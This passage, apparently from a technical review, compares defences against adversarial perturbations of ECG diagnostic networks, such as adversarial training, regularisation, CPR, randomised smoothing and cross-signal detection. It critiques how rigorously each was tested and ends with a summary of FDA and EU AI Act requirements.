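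Making networks resistant to attacks did not make them robust to noise in general. On single heartbeats, the undefended network did slightly better under white noise than any of Ma and Liang's defended networks. On 12-lead recordings, adversarial training helped under mild white noise, but accuracy dropped sharply as the noise grew.

### Which examples to train on

Jia and Liao tested training on PGD examples, SCAR examples and a mixture of both as defences against SCAR, their universal attack that makes smooth, disease-like changes. An undefended network was 4.1% robust against PGD. Training on PGD examples gave 90.2% robustness against SCAR, but training on SCAR examples gave only 2.98% robustness against noise attacks, no better than no defence. The mixture also gave 90.2% robustness against SCAR, with a clean accuracy of 71.2%.

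"Robustness" here probably means the share of decisions that the attack failed to change. The percentages can't all be accuracies, because a network that is right about 71.2% of clean ECGs would hardly be right about 90.2% of attacked ones. A network that gave every patient the same diagnosis would score 100% for robustness defined this way. Jia and Liao also don't say whether they recomputed SCAR for each defended network or reused a perturbation made for the undefended one, which would be a much easier test to pass.

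The imbalance may arise because SCAR contains nothing above 15 Hz, so training on it does not penalise a network for relying on faster changes. For a linear classifier with 60,000 inputs, an attacker who avoided the 3,600 smooth directions would still have 56,400 others, and the attack's advantage over random noise would fall only from a factor of 245 to about 237.

But smoothness can't be the whole explanation. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a single-lead network on the smooth attack by Han and colleagues. Its accuracy under PGD was 78.6%, compared with 39.1% for an undefended network. Unlike SCAR, the attack by Han and colleagues allows frequencies well above 15 Hz and varies from one recording to the next. A network trained on SCAR may learn to ignore SCAR's one shared waveform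 without becoming less sensitive to anything else.

Jia and Liao argue that the mixture teaches a network to distinguish real disease from forgery. They do not report how well the defended networks detect real heart attacks, the result that would support this claim.

### Transfer to another hospital

Adversarial training might also prepare a network for a new data source. Eriksson, Schön and Ribeiro tested this in *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram* (2024). They trained networks to detect atrial fibrillation on the German PTB-XL dataset, then fine-tuned them on 34,583 Brazilian ECGs. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which suits rare conditions. Random guessing would score about 0.02 here.

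After fine-tuning, an ordinary network scored 0.685, and one trained adversarially with a maximum budget of 0.01 scored 0.732. The adversarially trained network needed only about half as many Brazilian ECGs to match the ordinary one. With a budget of 0.05, the gain disappeared and the score fell to 0.684. Adversarial training took 40 minutes instead of 15, even though it began only halfway through the 20 training rounds.

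Resampling the test set suggests that the gain at 0.01 is not due to the chance selection of patients. But the comparison covers only one diagnosis and one pair of datasets, with no repeated training runs. The baselines may also have been weak. A network trained from scratch on 311,196 Brazilian ECGs, nine times as many, scored the same 0.685 as the ordinary fine-tuned network, so something other than the amount of data may have limited both. Eriksson and colleagues caution that robustness to attacks and robustness to a change of hospital are not necessarily the same.

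### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack was made for a different network. Shao and colleagues measured this effect on the single-lead data that Han and colleagues had used. They tested defended networks on smooth adversarial examples computed on undefended ones, then repeated the attack with full access to each defended network. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

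| Defence | Attack made for an undefended network | Attack made for the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8 | 42.2 |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 83.6 | 73.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.4 |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.3 | 82.7 |

Jacobian regularisation penalises large derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input. It seemed to undo most of the damage in the first test but did not help in the second. Defensive distillation, which trains one network on another's output probabilities, also lost most of its benefit in the second test, while adversarial training lost only five points.

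Shao and colleagues propose adversarial distillation, which adds adversarial examples to both stages of distillation. It did best, but it beat plain adversarial training by only about two points and requires training two networks. The reported losses imply that all the networks had a clean accuracy of about 86 to 87%, so on this dataset adversarial training took longer but did not reduce clean accuracy. Adversarial training and adversarial distillation had an advantage over the other three defences because only they used adversarial examples in training. Those examples came from the same type of attack that the test used, though the test attack ran for more steps.

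Noise-to-signal regularisation comes from Ma and Liang. It uses the fact that a network built from standard piecewise linear parts behaves like a linear function close to any given input. If w holds the weights of that local function for the correct class and z is the score, a change of at most ε per value can move the score by no more than ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training adds the penalty

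β · log(1 + R), with R = ε‖w‖₁ / |z|,

so the network learns to keep this worst possible movement small compared with the score itself. The bound holds only while the attack stays within the region where the network is linear.

Ma and Liang attacked each defended network directly with 100 steps of PGD. At a budget of 1% of the peak, an ordinary 12-lead network's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Networks with noise-to-signal regularisation, Jacobian regularisation or adversarial training kept more than 60% on average. Jacobian regularisation worked here but failed against the informed attacker in Shao and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different datasets, budgets and penalty weights, so its protection may depend on careful tuning.

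In the same experiments, the two regularised networks kept over 80% accuracy under 100 steps of the smooth attack at the same budget. Smoothing restricts the attacker, so a defence tested only against smooth perturbations tends to look stronger than it is.

Ma and Liang also dropped four of the six limb leads, which loses no information because they can be calculated from the other two. An attacker who alters the remaining eight leads cannot break Einthoven's law, but has a third fewer values to change.

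### Separating the heartbeat from the background

CPR, a defence by Jia and Liao, builds in a stronger assumption, that the diagnosis depends on the P, QRS and T waves and everything else is background. One encoder turns an ECG into a content vector z_c and another into a style vector z_s. A mask M marks the waves, and a decoder D must rebuild the signal from the two vectors. The reconstruction loss is

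‖(x − D(z_c, z_s)) ⊙ M‖² + α ‖(x − D(0, z_s)) ⊙ (1 − M)‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies sample by sample. The first term covers the waves. The second requires the style vector to rebuild the background alone. Further terms keep the two vectors independent and require the content vector to stay the same when the decoder combines it with another recording's style.

The table gives results on PTB-XL under the smooth attack. CardioDefense is a denoising method, and the last row shows adversarial training on the same attack.

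| Defence | Clean F1 | F1 under attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.687 |
| Median smoothing | 0.796 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| CardioDefense | 0.801 | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.764 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 | 0.856 |

CPR was clearly more effective than median smoothing, with almost no loss of performance on clean ECGs. When it was applied unchanged to the Chinese Chapman dataset, the F1 score under attack was 0.437, compared with 0.392 for the undefended network. Adversarial training did even better than CPR on PTB-XL, also with no real loss on clean ECGs. Jia and Liao label it an "oracle" because the network had been trained on the same attack used in the test.

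Much of CPR's gain may not come from physiology. One of its loss terms pulls the content vector of an ECG towards that of an adversarial copy made with a single gradient step, which is a form of adversarial training. An ablation also suggests that the physiological part contributes little by itself, since adding the wave mask to an ordinary network gave an F1 of 0.533 under attack, the same as no defence, and lowered the clean score to 0.772. Removing the consistency constraints from the full method lowered its score under attack from 0.613 to 0.273 in the same ablation. The paper does not report a version that lacks only the adversarial term.

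Jia and Liao also prove that no perturbation outside the mask affects a simplified, linear version of the content encoder. The proof doesn't cover perturbations inside the mask. An attacker who knew about the defence would alter the waves themselves, where a small change can also matter most to a doctor.

### Training in an autoencoder's latent space

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* uses a pretrained model to make the training examples. An autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, which rebuilds the signal from the encoder's vector. The researchers adapted one to children's ECGs and perturbed the vector instead of the trace:

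x_adv = Dec( Enc(x) + δ ).

The decoder has learned to produce ECGs, so its output should look more natural than a trace with noise added directly. The classifier is a supervised network that detects a weakly pumping left ventricle. Training runs 20 PGD steps on δ, but only for the 30% of recordings the classifier is least certain about.

The aim was to help hospitals with few labelled ECGs. Training on a tenth of the 124,265 available recordings lowered the overall AUROC from 0.94 to 0.88, and adversarial training brought it within 0.03 of the full-data result. The benefit was larger for patients with pacemakers, whose ECGs are unusual. For detecting severe weakness in this group, the AUROCs were:

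| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the data, ordinary training | 0.59 |
| A tenth of the data, perturbed traces | 0.63 |
| A tenth of the data, perturbed vectors | 0.67 |
| All the data, ordinary training | 0.69 |

Perturbing the vector therefore helped more than perturbing the trace, which is some evidence that the learned representation of plausible ECGs is useful. The researchers tested the classifier only on unaltered recordings, so the result doesn't show that it is secure against attacks. They also don't report having cardiologists check that the decoded ECGs kept their correct labels. As printed, the objective rewards altered ECGs for differing from their originals, the opposite of its stated purpose, though this is probably a misprint.

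### Checking one signal against another

A system can look for signs that someone has altered the recording, instead of making the classifier more robust. The ECG and the arterial pressure wave both follow the heartbeat, so a forged ECG may not match a genuine pressure recording. Cai and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *Detecting Signal Injection Attack-Based Morphological Alterations of ECG Measurements*, reported over 90% accuracy with this idea. Their fuller version, *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems* (2018), reached over 98%.

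The later method takes three seconds of both signals and rescales each to run from 0 to 1. It plots one against the other on a grid of 50 by 50 squares and marks every square that the curve touches. Ten minutes of a user's own recordings supply genuine images, and pairing the user's pressure with other people's ECGs supplies altered ones. For each class, principal component analysis finds the ten patterns that best describe its images. The system then rebuilds a new image u from each set of patterns:

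u′ = PᵀP(u − μ) + μ.

P holds the patterns and μ is the average image of the class. The system raises an alarm if the patterns from altered pairs rebuild the image more closely than those from genuine pairs. It can also use the ECG as the reference to check a suspect pressure signal.

The simulated attack replaced the user's ECG with another person's, a much larger change than an optimised perturbation. Each square covers 2% of the ECG's height, so a smaller change moves a point by at most one square and might go unnoticed. Rescaling also hides any change in overall voltage, and the filter in these tests removed everything below 1 Hz, including some of the slow changes that can imitate ST elevation.

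Even an accurate detector may raise frequent false alarms. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a 2% false-alarm rate would give 24 false alarms an hour. Cai and Venkatasubramanian also assume that the attacker cannot alter the pressure signal, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. More generally, Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about a detector can design examples that fool both it and the classifier.

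In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) trained detectors of false glucose readings only on the patients whose forecasts were hardest to manipulate. One detector's recall, the share of attacks it caught, rose by 27.5%. They chose those patients by first simulating the attack, so the benefit might not carry over to a different attack.

### Ensembles that disagree

An ensemble offers another kind of warning, because its networks may disagree about an altered recording. Networks trained in the same way tend to share weaknesses, so Wiedeman and Wang trained theirs to use different features. They added the loss

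−log(1 − r²),

where r² is the share of the variation in one network's features that a linear formula can predict from another's. They also gave different frequency bands to different networks. Decorrelation added only about ten minutes to a training time of nearly six hours per network.

When all its networks were attacked directly, the ensemble with both methods preserved little accuracy. At the smallest budget for smooth attacks on 12-lead recordings, it was right 24.4% of the time, compared with 29.1% for an ordinary ensemble. But averaged over all possible alarm thresholds, it marked 60.9% of its wrong answers as uncertain, compared with only 26.6% for the ordinary ensemble.

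That could be useful if a hospital sends uncertain recordings to a doctor. But the attack aimed only to cause a wrong diagnosis. An attacker who knew about the uncertainty score could also try to make all the networks agree on a wrong answer, which would be a harder test.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing is the only method here with a mathematical guarantee for each recording. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an ECG many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the guarantee in 2019. Suppose the network chooses the leading class with probability at least p_A under this noise, and each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is larger than p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than

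(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee holds against any attacker, including one who knows the defence. It promises the same answer, not the correct one. A developer can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so in practice the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

For an ECG, the guaranteed distance is short. With noise of 0.1 mV and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.233 mV for the whole recording, or less than 0.001 mV per value when spread evenly over 60,000 values. Protecting against every change of up to 0.01 mV per value would require a distance of 2.45 mV. At the same probabilities, that would take noise of about 1.05 mV, which would obscure most heartbeats.

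Jia and Liao report an F1 score of 0.632 for randomised smoothing, but they measured it under one attack, so it does not show how many recordings had a useful guarantee. Randomised smoothing also takes more computation to run than CPR, because the network must process many noisy copies of each ECG, while CPR needs only one pass.

### How hard the tests were

The defences differ as much in how researchers tested them as in their scores.

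| Defence | Attack made for the defended model? | Attack in the test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Shao and colleagues) | Yes | Smooth attack, 60 steps; PGD, 20 steps | Longer training |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation (Ma and Liang) | Yes | PGD and smooth attack, 100 steps each | 12 hours of training instead of 2 |
| Mixture of PGD and SCAR examples | Not specified | SCAR | Longer training; clean accuracy of 71.2% |
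| CPR | Not specified | Smooth attack | Two encoders and a decoder to train |
| Randomised smoothing | Not specified | Smooth attack | Many passes per ECG |
| Latent-space training | No attack | None | An autoencoder; longer training |
| Cross-signal check | No | Another person's ECG | A trusted pressure sensor; calibration for each user |
| Decorrelated ensemble | Yes | PGD and smooth attack on all networks | Several networks to train and run |

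Adversarial training and noise-to-signal regularisation have the best evidence, because models trained with them kept much of their accuracy when the attacker had full access to the model. But these results cover only small perturbations and a few datasets.

Applying either method to a foundation model would raise new problems. If the encoder stays frozen, the head can use only the encoder's existing features, and has to rely on those that are both useful for the diagnosis and hard to disturb. Updating the whole encoder removes this limit, but every PGD step then runs through a much larger network, and the updates may erase some of what the encoder learned in pretraining. A provider could instead make the encoder robust once, before release. Every hospital using it would then have to accept the provider's choice of perturbation budget, along with any resulting loss of sensitivity to small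 changes that matter.

### Legal requirements

Ma and Liang complained in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared AI software for reading ECGs while neglecting adversarial robustness. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of software components. The section does not specify a test for adversarial examples. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider, but FDA guidance is not binding.

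The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist tampering, and lists adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the threats that developers must address "where appropriate". Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

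Article 15 does not set a perturbation budget or a standard attack, so the results of an assessment will depend heavily on the tests that developers and assessors choose. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, a network with Jacobian regularisation would have looked safe if tested with a transfer attack, but defenceless if tested with an attack designed for that network.
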